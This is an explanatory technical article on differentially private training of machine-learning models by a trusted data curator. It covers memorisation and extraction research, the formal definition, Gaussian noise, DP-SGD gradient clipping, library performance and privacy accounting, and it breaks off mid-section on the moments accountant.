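# Differentially private model training by a trusted data holder

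## What differential privacy promises and who the trusted curator is

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any one person's data. An organisation that holds many people's records can train a machine-learning model under this limit by adding random noise during training. Anyone who later uses or inspects the model can learn only a limited amount from it about any single contributor. The organisation still sees all the records, and researchers call it the trusted curator because contributors rely on it to keep the raw data safe and add the noise properly.

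Such a limit is needed because trained models can reproduce pieces of their training data. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a piece of training text if its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, store that text in some form. Extraction happens when the model produces the text as output. Short overlaps happen by chance, so researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), or about 37 words, before they call it extraction. Cooper and his co-authors extracted the whole first Harry Potter novel, more than 300 pages, nearly word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download.

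Much shorter strings matter for privacy. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reported that GPT-2 output email addresses and Twitter handles, though mostly those of well-known people, whose details had probably appeared many times in the training text. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested this more systematically in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*. They checked by hand 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in a public training corpus, then gave models the text that came just before each one. The largest model they tried, Pythia-6.9b, completed 13.6% of them exactly, and the smallest, about a fortieth of the size, completed 2.7%. A few of these matches may be guesses, since an email address often repeats a name that appears just before it.

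Subramani and colleagues recommend filtering personal details out of the training data, which helps, but much of what identifies a person is not a name or a number. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney found the governor of Massachusetts in a database of medical records that had no names on them, by matching gender, zip code and birth date against a public list of voters. Those three facts single out 87% of the US population. Near and Darais (2023) describe this case in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issued the final version in March 2025.

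Language models can now do this kind of matching from ordinary prose. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, handles and links from summaries of the users' posts, then had an AI agent with web search try to identify each user. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly. The rate for careful users would be lower, because people who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. The attack works on text rather than on a trained model, but a model that reproduces a scrubbed record reveals the same clues.

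Filtering out some people's data can also expose other people's. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, trained GPT-2 XL on text in which each email address occurred exactly once. When they removed some people's addresses and retrained, the model revealed other people's addresses that it had not revealed before. One person's exposure therefore depends on everybody else's data, and a filter that checks one record at a time cannot account for that.

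It is hard to decide what counts as a leak, because a model can correctly guess information it never saw. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model further on private discharge summaries from a German hospital. Given the fifty tokens before a person's name and the name's first letter, the model completed the name correctly 91 times. Before this training, it had done so 25 times, presumably by guessing common names, so only the difference can be attributed to the records. Differential privacy is based on a similar comparison, between the model trained with a person's data and the model that training would have produced without it.

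### The three parties

When a company runs a chat service and trains a model on its users' messages, the users are the contributors. The company is the curator because it gathers the messages in one place and runs the training. Everyone who gets the model or its answers is a recipient, including a customer, a stranger who downloads the weights, and an attacker who wants to know what one particular user wrote.

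The guarantee holds across a line between the curator and the recipients. A NIST blog post, *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, calls this line the privacy barrier. Nobody needs to trust the recipients, who may study the model for as long as they like and combine it with anything else they know. On the curator's side of the line the raw messages lie open, and the contributors have to assume that the company will not read them, will not pass them on and will not be hacked. This arrangement is the central model of differential privacy. (In the local model, by contrast, each person randomises their own data before sending it, so the line runs in front of the curator.)

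*How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide from Google researchers, lists the points at which an outsider might gain access: the raw data, the training set made from it, the updates computed during training, partly trained models, the finished weights and the finished model's predictions. It treats ordinary security, with access limited to a few people, as the main defence for the early points. Differential privacy matters most for the weights and the predictions, because the curator cannot restrict access to those in the same way and still have a product.

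### The definition

Two datasets are neighbours if one is the other plus a single record. Some researchers instead define neighbours as datasets that differ by replacing one record with another. A replacement is a removal and an addition together, so a guarantee stated for replacement is about twice as strong as one with the same numbers stated for addition or removal. Comparisons between published figures often go wrong because they ignore this difference.

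Write M for a procedure that takes in a dataset, makes some random choices and puts out a result. Here M is the whole training run and the result is the model. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The set S can be any event an attacker might care about, such as "the model finishes this sentence with Maria's address". That event must have nearly the same probability whether or not Maria's record is in the data. The limit applies in both directions because D and D′ can be swapped. The probabilities come only from the random choices inside M. The limit holds wherever the data came from and whatever the attacker already knows, and it covers every possible pair of neighbours, whatever the other records are. Changes in other people's data can therefore have the ripple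 effects that Borkar and colleagues found, but they cannot push Maria's exposure above the limit. A procedure without randomness can satisfy the definition only if it ignores its data.

The number ε is easiest to understand as a limit on how much the model can change an observer's odds that Maria's record was in the training data. If δ is zero, studying the model can multiply the observer's initial odds by at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 for ε = 1 and about 2,980 for ε = 8.

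| Observer's belief before seeing the model | Highest possible belief after, ε = 1 | Highest possible belief after, ε = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 73% | 99.97% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 75% |

If someone starts with a 1% suspicion, the formula allows them to become nearly certain when ε = 8, but they would remain doubtful when ε = 1. Near and Darais write that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, and that values approaching 20, which some organisations have used, do not always give meaningful protection. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, people in deep learning usually accept values up to about 10.

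An ε of 8 still has some value. The limit is for the worst case, the best conceivable attack on the most exposed record. It also constrains attackers who need to be confident in their conclusions. If a test for Maria's presence wrongly flags only one absent person in 10,000, then at ε = 8 it can detect her at most about 30% of the time.

The measured benefits are harder to interpret. Szep and colleagues trained a model on the hospital summaries with ε between 2 and 8 and found that its output matched names from the records over 60% less often. But this looser count accepts a match with any name in the dataset, and the untouched model scored almost as high on it as the model trained without noise. Worse output in general must therefore explain part of the drop, and Szep and colleagues did notice that their private models sometimes repeated themselves.

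The second number, δ, allows for rare failures and has to be tiny. Suppose a curator holds a million records and publishes each one in full with probability 0.001. This scheme satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, yet it exposes about a thousand people. Curators therefore usually keep δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of records, so that the expected number of people exposed this way stays far below one. The noise they use in practice fails less severely, because when it misses the stated ε, it still satisfies a somewhat larger one.

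### One message or one person

The differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as a record. Researchers call this the privacy unit, and for text it might be a single message, a passage of fixed length, or everything one person wrote.

Suppose a user has sent the chat service 500 messages, many of them about her diabetes, and the company trains with ε = 1, treating each message as a separate record. Recipients can then learn very little about whether any particular message was in the data. They may still learn a great deal about her, because the model can pick up what the 500 messages have in common. A procedure that is (ε, δ)-private for one record is (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ)-private for a group of k records. For her 500 messages together, that means ε = 500, which puts no meaningful limit on what recipients can learn about her.

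The guarantee weakens substantially even for modest groups. Ponomareva and colleagues work through a case with at most 20 examples per person, where an ε of 2 for each example becomes an ε of 40 for the person, and δ must be 10⁻²⁴ for each example to be about 5 in a million for the person. To give the diabetic user an ε of 5 this way, the company would need an ε of 0.01 for each message and a δ about 74,000 times smaller than the one it wants for her as a person.

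It is better to take the person as the unit from the start, or to cap how many messages anyone can contribute. Even then, if the woman's friends also mention her illness, their messages belong to their own units, so removing all her data leaves those messages in place. Ponomareva and colleagues consider the choice of unit for text a hard problem and one reason differential privacy does not fully match what people expect when they hear that their writing is private.

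### How much noise: sensitivity and the Gaussian mechanism

To hide one person's contribution, the curator has to know how large that contribution could be. The sensitivity of a computed quantity is the most it can change when one privacy unit is added, removed or replaced by another. A count of people has sensitivity 1. An average of unbounded numbers has infinite sensitivity, because one extreme entry can change it by any amount. The curator can limit the sensitivity by fixing a range in advance and moving every number outside it to the nearer end. This distorts the answer slightly if some genuine values lie outside the range. A wider range reduces the distortion but requires more noise.

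The Gaussian mechanism then adds to the true answer a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. In its classical form, the width of the curve is

standard deviation = S · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

where S is the sensitivity. If the answer is a list of numbers, S is the straight-line length of the largest possible change, and the curator adds a separate draw to each entry. The formula is valid only for ε below 1. Later versions of the mechanism cover larger values.

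Suppose a curator wants to publish the average age of 10,000 people, with ages limited to the range from 0 to 100 and the number of people already public. One person can change the sum by at most 100, so the sensitivity of the average is 100/10,000, or 0.01 years. Take ε = 0.5 and δ = one in a million. The factor √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) in the Gaussian mechanism is then about 5.3, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 × 5.3 / 0.5, or about 0.11 years. If the true average is 41.30, the curator might publish 41.22 or 41.41, an error too small to matter for most purposes. With only 100 people and the same ε and δ, the sensitivity is a hundred times larger and the noise has a standard deviation of more than ten years, which makes the published figure useless.

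The formula can be pictured as two bell curves, one for the data with a given person and one for the data without. In the larger example, their centres are at most 0.01 years apart and each has a standard deviation of about 0.11 years. The curves nearly coincide, so almost any published figure is about as likely under one as under the other. The ratio between them exceeds e^0.5 only more than five standard deviations from the centre. Fewer than one draw in ten million falls that far out, which is well below the δ that the curator has allowed.

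### From an average to a trained model

Training a model, like calculating an average age, relies on averaging. A model is a long list of adjustable numbers. The gradient for one training example is a list of the same length that gives the direction and strength of the change to each number that would improve the model on that example. In each of many thousands of training steps, the curator takes a batch of examples, averages their gradients and shifts the model's numbers slightly in the direction given by the average.

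The curator can therefore add Gaussian noise to the averaged gradient, as it did to the average age. Unlike an age, a gradient has no natural range, so the curator has to impose one.

A model trained on noisy gradients is private because of two properties of differential privacy, post-processing and composition. Post-processing means that anything computed from a differentially private result, without using the data again, keeps the same guarantee. Composition means that several differentially private computations on the same data are also differentially private when taken together, with an ε and a δ no larger than the sums of the separate ones. The finished model is computed from the noisy gradients, so it needs no further noise, and neither do its answers or a smaller model trained on those answers. An attacker cannot undo the protection by analyzing the model, because that analysis is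 also post-processing.

### The 2006 setting and what it left out

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the definition in 2006, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. Earlier work had covered noisy sums of values between 0 and 1, and they showed that a curator can protect almost any numerical function of a database by fitting the noise to the function's sensitivity. Their version had an ε but no δ, and they called it ε-indistinguishability. The name "differential privacy", which Michael Schroeder suggested, and the variant with δ both date from the same year. Dwork and her colleagues described ε as a parameter "chosen by policy", whereas sensitivity is a property of the function.

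Their setting already included a curator, a trusted server that holds the database and returns noisy answers to analysts' questions. They assumed the server could be trusted and did not discuss what would justify that trust. Private model training keeps the same arrangement, but a training run replaces the analyst's question.

Differential privacy does not hide facts about a population. In the journal version of their paper, Dwork and colleagues (2016) illustrate this with Alice, whom an observer knows to be a smoker. A study finds that smoking goes with lung disease, and the observer concludes that Alice is at high risk. That conclusion may well harm her, but differential privacy permits it because the study would have found the same link without her record. A definition that forbade such conclusions would forbid learning anything useful from data.

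This gap is wide for language models. A model trained on many people's messages can learn how writing reflects age, illness or income, and a recipient can use the model to infer these traits about someone whose messages were not in the training data. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) cites legal scholars who argue that privacy law has also overlooked such inferred data.

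The definition also doesn't protect anyone from the curator, because it limits only what comes out of the computation. If the company's staff read the messages, the company sells them, or an intruder copies them from its server, the value of ε makes no difference. Near and Darais write that a breach of the raw data will "completely nullify" any guarantee the curator has established for it.

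## One training step: clipping each gradient and adding noise

To add noise only once, to the finished weights of an ordinarily trained model, a curator would have to base the amount on the weights' sensitivity, which is the furthest that one example can move them. Nobody knows a useful limit on that distance for a neural network. Training takes thousands of steps and each one starts where the last ended, so one unusual example early on might greatly change the final weights. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) argues that noise chosen for the worst case would make the model useless.

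For some simpler models, there is a known limit on how far one example can shift the trained weights. Training tries to minimise the loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the data. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl, it has a single lowest point, which one example can shift only slightly. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Bassily, Smith and Thakurta, 2014) describes earlier methods that add noise directly to this point. In units where the possible weights span a distance of 1 and no gradient is longer than 1, the noise has a total length of about p/(Δεn), where p is the number of weights, n is the number of examples and Δ is the least curvature of the bowl. With 100 weights, 100,000 examples, and ε and Δ both equal to 1, this length is only 0.001. The formula does not apply to neural networks, because their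 loss has many valleys.

With gradients, the curator does not have to discover the sensitivity, because it can impose one at every step.

### From noisy gradients to DP-SGD

Bassily and colleagues credit Oliver Williams and Frank McSherry with the first study of gradient descent with noisy updates. In 2013, Shuang Song, Kamalika Chaudhuri and Anand Sarwate divided the data into small batches with no examples in common and added noise to each batch's gradient. According to Bassily and colleagues, this method's guaranteed error, summed over all n examples, grows at least as fast as √n.

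Their own method draws one example at random, with replacement, at each of about n² steps, where n is the number of examples. Most steps don't use any given person's record, which greatly reduces the privacy loss, and the guaranteed total error no longer grows with n, apart from logarithmic factors. For 10,000 examples, ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, their formula adds noise to every weight at each step that is about 100 times the length of the longest possible gradient. The model makes progress only because the noise mostly cancels out over 100 million steps.

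Bassily and colleagues did not have to clip gradients because they assumed that no gradient could exceed a known length. They also assumed that the loss was convex. Neural networks satisfy neither condition. Abadi and colleagues dropped both assumptions and had the curator shorten any gradient that was too long. They also used batches of hundreds or thousands of examples and found a much tighter way to count the privacy loss. Papernot and Thakurta's *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy* attributes the resulting method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), to all three papers. "Stochastic" refers to the random choice of batches, which ordinary training also uses.

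### The step, line by line

The model has weights θ, and its loss on example x is ℓ(θ; x). There are N training examples, and the intended batch size is B. The curator chooses a clipping norm C, a noise multiplier σ and a learning rate η. One step of DP-SGD goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch. Each of the N examples enters it independently with probability B/N, so the batch holds B examples on average, but the exact number varies.
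2. Compute the gradient of each example in the batch separately: gᵢ = ∇ℓ(θ; xᵢ).
3. Clip each gradient to a length of at most C: ḡᵢ = gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖), where ‖gᵢ‖ is the straight-line length of gᵢ. A gradient shorter than C stays as it is, and a longer one keeps its direction but shrinks to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add noise: s = Σ ḡᵢ + z, with z drawn from N(0, σ²C²I). This means separate Gaussian noise for every weight, with standard deviation σC.
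5. Divide by B and update the weights: θ ← θ − η · s/B.

Adding or removing one example changes the sum in line 4 by at most C, so C is the sensitivity. (It would be 2C if neighbouring datasets differed by replacing one example.) The noise scale is σ times the sensitivity, so the privacy of a step depends on σ and on how often examples enter the batch, but not on C. A privacy accountant, a procedure described in the next section, computes the total ε and δ for all the steps.

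Abadi and colleagues divide the noisy sum of gradients by the intended batch size B, because the actual number of examples in the batch depends slightly on who is in the data. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) divides by the actual number, which makes no difference if every batch has the same size. If the random draw produces an empty batch, the curator still has to add noise, since a step without noise would reveal that the batch was empty. A single example whose gradient is "not a number", for instance because of a division by zero, can make the whole sum "not a number" and so reveal that the example was present.

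The last line can use any update rule that works from the noisy gradient alone, because post-processing preserves the privacy guarantee. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight using the history of that weight's gradients.

### Why clipping comes before averaging

Many engineers already clip gradients to keep an occasional huge step from destabilizing training. For that purpose, they can average the gradients in a batch first and then clip the average. That order doesn't work for privacy, so differentially private training clips each example's gradient before averaging.

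Suppose one example in a batch of 1,000 has a gradient a million times longer than the others. That gradient almost entirely determines the direction of the average, and clipping the average to length C shortens it without changing its direction. Without the example, the average might have pointed the opposite way, so the example can change the clipped average by as much as 2C. If the curator instead clips each gradient to length C before averaging, the example can change the average by at most C/1000. Clipping after averaging would therefore require 2,000 times as much noise for the same privacy.

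### A worked step

Take a model with only two weights, a batch of three examples, C = 1 and σ = 1.

| Gradient | Length | After clipping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) |

The clipped gradients add up to (0.9, 0.2). The curator adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each number, then divides both by 3. Without noise, the average would be (0.30, 0.07). After the division, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.33 per weight, so this step is mostly noise.

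With 3,000 examples in the same mix, the sum grows to (900, 200), but the noise on the sum still has a standard deviation of 1 because one example can change the sum by no more than 1. Dividing by 3,000 gives the same average as before, (0.30, 0.07), and reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.00033 per weight.

The noise's effect on learning therefore depends on the noise multiplier divided by the batch size, σ/B. This noise-to-batch ratio is 1/3 in the small batch and 1/3,000 in the large one. With C = 1, it equals the standard deviation of the noise in the averaged gradient. McKenna and colleagues use it in place of σ to predict how well a model will learn, because in most practical settings the added noise outweighs the chance variation between batches. They trained every model with batches of 1,024 examples at 18 noise levels, then calculated which combinations of larger batches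 and larger σ would have given the same ratios. This let them avoid training with huge batches, although they expected it to underestimate the benefit of large batches somewhat.

Larger batches use each example more often, which increases the privacy loss, and they require more computation per step.

The example with two weights also understates the noise in a real model. Every weight gets its own noise, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. In a model with 100 million weights, noise of 0.00033 per weight has a total length of about 3.3, while the average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1. The model can still learn because the noise points in a new random direction at every step, while the gradients of successive batches tend to point in similar directions.

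### Choosing the clipping norm

The noise added to the sum has a standard deviation of σC, so a higher clipping norm C means more noise. A low clipping norm shortens long gradients but leaves short ones unchanged, which can change the direction of the sum. For example, suppose a model has a single weight, and one example has a gradient of 10 while two others have gradients of −1. The gradients sum to 8, but after clipping to length 1 they sum to −1, so the update moves the weight in the opposite direction.

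The table below uses the three gradients from the worked step to show both effects. It keeps σ at 1, and its last column is the length of the clipped sum divided by the standard deviation of the noise on each weight.

| Clipping norm C | Clipped sum | Angle from the unclipped sum | Sum relative to noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | (3.3, 2.4) | 0° | 0.82 |
| 2 | (1.5, 0) | 36° | 0.75 |
| 1 | (0.9, 0.2) | 24° | 0.92 |
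| 0.5 | (0.6, 0.3) | 9° | 1.34 |
| 0.1 | (0.12, 0.06) | 9° | 1.34 |

The error in direction is largest at C = 2, where clipping shortens only the longest gradient, and not at the smallest C. From 0.5 downwards, all three gradients end up equally long, so lowering C further shrinks the sum and the noise by the same factor. The curator can undo that by raising the learning rate. Three made-up gradients are weak evidence about real training, but the last two rows show what happens whenever every gradient in a batch is longer than C. Each step is then an average of the gradients' directions, multiplied by C, as *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (2026) also describes.

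This may be part of the reason why low clipping norms do better in practice than theory once suggested. According to *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), clipping introduces a lasting error, so the model settles within a certain distance of the lowest point of the loss instead of continuing to approach it. Yet *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (2020) noted that DP-SGD often remains effective with a small clipping norm, and called this a gap in the theory. McKenna and colleagues set C to 1 and checked that most gradients were longer than that, as earlier researchers had recommended.

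Abadi and colleagues had suggested a higher value, the median length of the unclipped gradients. The curator would have to calculate it from the private data, so strictly speaking the median needs noise too.

### Normalising instead of clipping

If most gradients end up with length C anyway, the curator can drop the threshold and rescale all of them. Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Clipping*, replace the clipping rule with

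ḡ = g / (‖g‖ + γ)

where γ is a small constant, typically 0.01. Every gradient then has a length below 1, so the sensitivity is 1 and there is no C to tune. This saves the curator some trial runs, each of which costs computing time and, if it uses the private data, some privacy.

The rule also lengthens short gradients. In the worked step, (0.3, 0.4) would grow from length 0.5 to 0.98 and count almost as much as (3, 4). A short gradient often belongs to an example that the model already handles well, so the rule gives such examples more influence than they would have in ordinary training. A variant, per-sample adaptive clipping, reduces the weight of very short gradients. *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026) describes it as balancing distortion and noise well.

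### Separate and changing clipping norms

The curator can clip each neural network layer's part of the gradient separately. Abadi and colleagues did this in their experiments on handwritten digits, with a clipping norm of 4 for each layer. The limit on the whole gradient's length is the square root of the sum of the squared layer limits, so 16 layers with a clipping norm of C each allow a length of up to 4C, and the noise must be scaled to that limit.

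Clipping each layer's gradients separately can save time. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, works from the last layer to the first. To clip the whole gradient, the curator has to wait until every layer is done, because the total length depends on all of them. With a separate norm for each layer, the curator can clip a layer's gradients as soon as they are computed and then discard them. *Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping* (2022) reports that this made private training almost as fast per step as ordinary training in many cases. Models trained with fixed per-layer norms tended to be worse than those trained with one norm for the whole gradient, but models trained with per-layer norms that adapted during training did as well or better.

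*DP-MacAdam* (2026) describes a still finer method, AdaClip, in which the curator keeps running estimates of the mean and spread of each weight's gradient. The curator subtracts the mean, divides by the spread, clips the result to length 1, adds noise and then reverses the first two operations. Weights whose gradients vary more therefore receive more noise.

Gradients also change in length during training, so a clipping norm that suits the first steps may not suit the last ones. The curator may change C at every step without additional privacy loss, provided the choice depends only on results that already contain noise. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) proves this for one such method. The proof relies on post-processing and on keeping the noise, σC, proportional to C.

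However, the noisy gradients contain little information about how many gradients the curator clipped. An earlier method by Om Thakkar, Galen Andrew and Brendan McMahan measures the fraction clipped and adjusts C until it is about half. This measurement uses the private data, so it needs its own noise and uses some of the privacy budget. *DC-SGD* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses some of the budget, to make a noisy histogram of the gradients' lengths from which it sets C.

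*SlaClip* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, ICML 2026) avoids the separate measurement. A gradient shorter than C leaves some of the permitted length unused, and the paper calls the unused part slack. The method attaches a few extra numbers to each clipped gradient and fills in more of them the shorter the gradient is. It keeps these numbers small enough that the gradient and the extra numbers together never exceed length C. The curator then sums everything and adds noise as usual. The summed extra numbers give a noisy count of how many gradients fell into each range of lengths, which the method uses to set the next C. Because the sensitivity is still C and σ is unchanged, each step has exactly the same privacy loss as in plain DP-SGD.

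The tally also shows when many gradients have become very short, which often happens late in training. A fixed target of one half does not account for this. In their own comparison, Zou and colleagues found that SlaClip had the best or second-best accuracy of the private methods in every setting and was less sensitive to the initial choice of C.

### Laplace noise in place of Gaussian

The Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, is the older choice for differential privacy and works well for single numbers. It suits gradients badly because the amount of noise depends on the sum of the absolute changes in all the weights, instead of the gradient's straight-line length. That sum can be larger than the length by a factor of up to the square root of the number of weights, which is about 11,000 for a model with 125 million weights.

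*LAP2* (Mohammady, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way around this. It clips gradients by straight-line length, as DP-SGD does. The k largest entries of a gradient of length C can add up to at most C√k. To represent the worst case, the method builds a list of entries in which the k largest add up to exactly this limit for every k. It then calculates the privacy loss for each entry and adds the losses up.

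| Model and task | ε | Accuracy with Gaussian noise | Accuracy with LAP2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 3.42 | 97.3% | 96.8% |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.13 | 87.4% | 79.0% |
| Pretrained image model, photographs | 0.5 | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Pretrained language model, film reviews | 0.54 | 87.2% | 87.9% |

Gaussian noise did better on the small network trained from scratch, and Laplace noise did slightly better when the researchers adapted a pretrained model. This is a little odd, because Mohammady and colleagues write that their method works best for small and medium-sized models.

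The stated values of ε may also be too low. The calculation adds up the privacy losses as if each weight had its own random batch. But each example is in the batch for all the weights or for none, so the losses rise together, and treating them as independent gives too low a total. If the stated values are too low, LAP2 used less noise than they require, and the comparison favours it unfairly. The case for replacing Gaussian noise in DP-SGD is therefore weak for now.

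### The computing cost of per-example gradients

Ordinary training needs only the total gradient for a batch, which a graphics processor computes efficiently in a few large matrix multiplications. DP-SGD also needs the length of each example's gradient, because it clips the gradients before adding them up. The obvious methods are to process examples one at a time, which leaves most of the processor idle, or to compute all the gradients at once and store them, which takes a lot of memory. In a model with 100 million weights, one gradient takes about 400 megabytes at the usual precision, so a card with 12 gigabytes of memory could hold at most 30 of them.

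Three techniques reduce the cost.

**Vectorised clipping in small groups.** The processor computes and clips the gradients of, say, 16 examples in parallel, adds them to a running total, discards them and moves on to the next 16. Memory use depends on the group size, so the curator can choose the largest group that fits in memory.

**Gradient accumulation.** The curator can add any number of groups to the running total, so even a small machine can use a batch of thousands. Abadi and colleagues did this in 2016. The curator adds noise only once, when the total is complete. Adding the full noise to each of 100 groups would make the noise in the total ten times as large.

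**Ghost clipping** computes the length of each example's gradient without constructing the gradient itself. In a simple layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, an example's gradient has a million entries, each the product of one input and one output error. The gradient's length is therefore the length of the list of inputs times the length of the list of errors. Once the curator knows the lengths, it multiplies each example's loss by its clipping factor, adds up the weighted losses, and runs backpropagation a second time on the sum, which gives the sum of the clipped gradients.

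The second run takes time, and each type of layer needs its own formula. McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026) add in *JAX-Privacy* that checking such code for correctness takes considerable expertise. They chose small vectorised groups for their library, which extends Google's numerical software JAX. Opacus, the main differential privacy library for the PyTorch framework, collects individual gradients during backpropagation and also offers a form of ghost clipping for some layers. TensorFlow Privacy, from 2019, is one of the oldest such libraries.

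McKenna and colleagues measured how many examples per second each library could process on one consumer graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. The table shows private training speed as a share of ordinary training speed in the same framework.

| Model type | Weights | JAX-Privacy | Opacus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional network (images) | 1 million | 50% | 15% |
| Convolutional network (images) | 10 million | 48% | 10% |
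| Convolutional network (images) | 100 million | 41% | 18% |
| State-space model (sequences) | 1 million | 99% | 19% |
| State-space model (sequences) | 10 million | 100% | 14% |
| State-space model (sequences) | 100 million | 80% | no figure |
| Transformer (sequences) | 1 million | 68% | 64% |
| Transformer (sequences) | 10 million | 75% | 64% |
| Transformer (sequences) | 100 million | 62% | no figure |

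For transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, private training took about 1.3 to 1.6 times as long per example. The developers of JAX-Privacy ran this test with both libraries on their default settings, so it may not show Opacus at its fastest. Convolutional networks have been difficult from the start. Abadi and colleagues' software could not compute individual gradients for convolutional layers, so they trained those layers on a public set of images and kept them fixed during the private training.

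Random batches vary in size, which slows training further because JAX compiles a program for one batch size and would have to recompile it whenever the size changed. To avoid this, JAX-Privacy pads each batch to a standard size with dummy examples that contribute nothing to the sum. Many other implementations shuffle the data and work through it in equal batches. This is faster and hardly affects accuracy, but the usual privacy calculation no longer applies.

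These demands no longer rule out large models. Google has used JAX-Privacy to adapt models with several billion weights on thousands of machines. It also used parts of the library to train VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights. *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* (Balle and McKenna, 2025) calls VaultGemma the most capable differentially private language model in the world.

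## Counting the privacy lost over a whole training run

Every step of DP-SGD produces a noisy gradient that reveals a little about the examples in its batch. A privacy accountant calculates how much all the steps reveal together from the sampling rate q (the chance that a given example enters a given batch), the noise multiplier σ, the number of steps T and the chosen δ. This calculation doesn't use the data, so the curator can run it before training to find the σ that gives the desired ε.

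Abadi and colleagues worked through a run of 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, in which each example is used about 100 times. The ε calculated for this run ranges from about 220 to less than 1, depending on the method of counting.

### The privacy loss variable

Let D be a dataset that contains Maria's record and D′ the same dataset without it. If the procedure M produces the result o, the privacy loss at o is

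L(o) = ln( Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o] )

The output o is evidence for Maria's presence when the loss L is positive and against it when L is negative. Training involves random choices, so o and L are both random. If L exceeds ε with probability at most δ, for every pair of neighbours and in both directions, the procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private. This condition is slightly stricter than necessary. The exact condition is that the average of 1 − e^(ε−L), counted as zero whenever L is below ε, is at most δ.

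In a single step, the worst case for Maria is an observer who knows everyone else's clipped gradients and subtracts them from the noisy sum. In units of the clipping norm, the result is a number z with standard deviation σ and a mean of 1 if her example is in the batch or 0 if it isn't. The privacy loss is (2z − 1)/(2σ²). When her example is in the batch, this loss averages 1/(2σ²) with a standard deviation of 1/σ, or about 0.03 and 0.25 for σ = 4.

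At δ = 10⁻⁵, such a step has an ε of about 0.9. Simply adding up the values for 10,000 steps gives an ε of about 9,000 and a δ of 0.1, which provide no meaningful privacy guarantee.

The privacy loss is positive in some steps and negative in others. When the losses are added over T steps, their fluctuations mostly cancel, so the spread of the total grows with √T instead of T. The average total does grow in proportion to T, but each step adds very little to it. The simple sum is larger because it assumes that the noise is at its most revealing in all 10,000 steps.

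### Amplification by sampling

An example that is not in a batch loses no privacy in that step, because the new noisy gradient doesn't depend on it. With q = 0.01, this is true of 99 steps in 100. But the benefit depends on keeping each batch's membership secret, because an observer who knew which 100 steps had used Maria's record could study only those steps, each of which has the full privacy loss.

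An observer who doesn't know has to reckon with both possibilities at every step:

Pr[result] = (1 − q) · Pr[result if not drawn] + q · Pr[result if drawn]

If the step is (ε, δ)-private for the examples in its batch, the second probability is at most e^ε times the first, plus δ. The weighted sum is therefore at most 1 + q(e^ε − 1) times the first, plus qδ. For the whole dataset, the step has an ε of ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), which is close to qε when ε is small, and a δ of qδ. In the run with σ = 4, this reduces a step's ε from 1.18 to 0.022 and its δ from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹.

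Ten thousand such steps still add up to an ε of about 220. Abadi and colleagues got 9.34 using the strong composition theorem of 2010, which accounts for cancellation between steps.

Without secret sampling, ε would be higher even with exact accounting. If the curator went through the data in a fixed, publicly known order, it would use Maria's record in 100 known steps, and the exact ε would be about 13.

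Batch sizes must also stay secret, because they depend partly on who was drawn. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026), in *Counting on Dummies*, call the assumption of secrecy "typically harmless" with a trusted curator. It fails when many devices send their contributions to a server that can count the messages.

### The moments accountant

Strong composition starts from the ε and δ of each step and ignores everything else about how the loss is distributed. Abadi and colleagues kept more of this information. For a positive number λ, they defined the log moment of a step as

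κ(λ) = ln E[e^(λL)]

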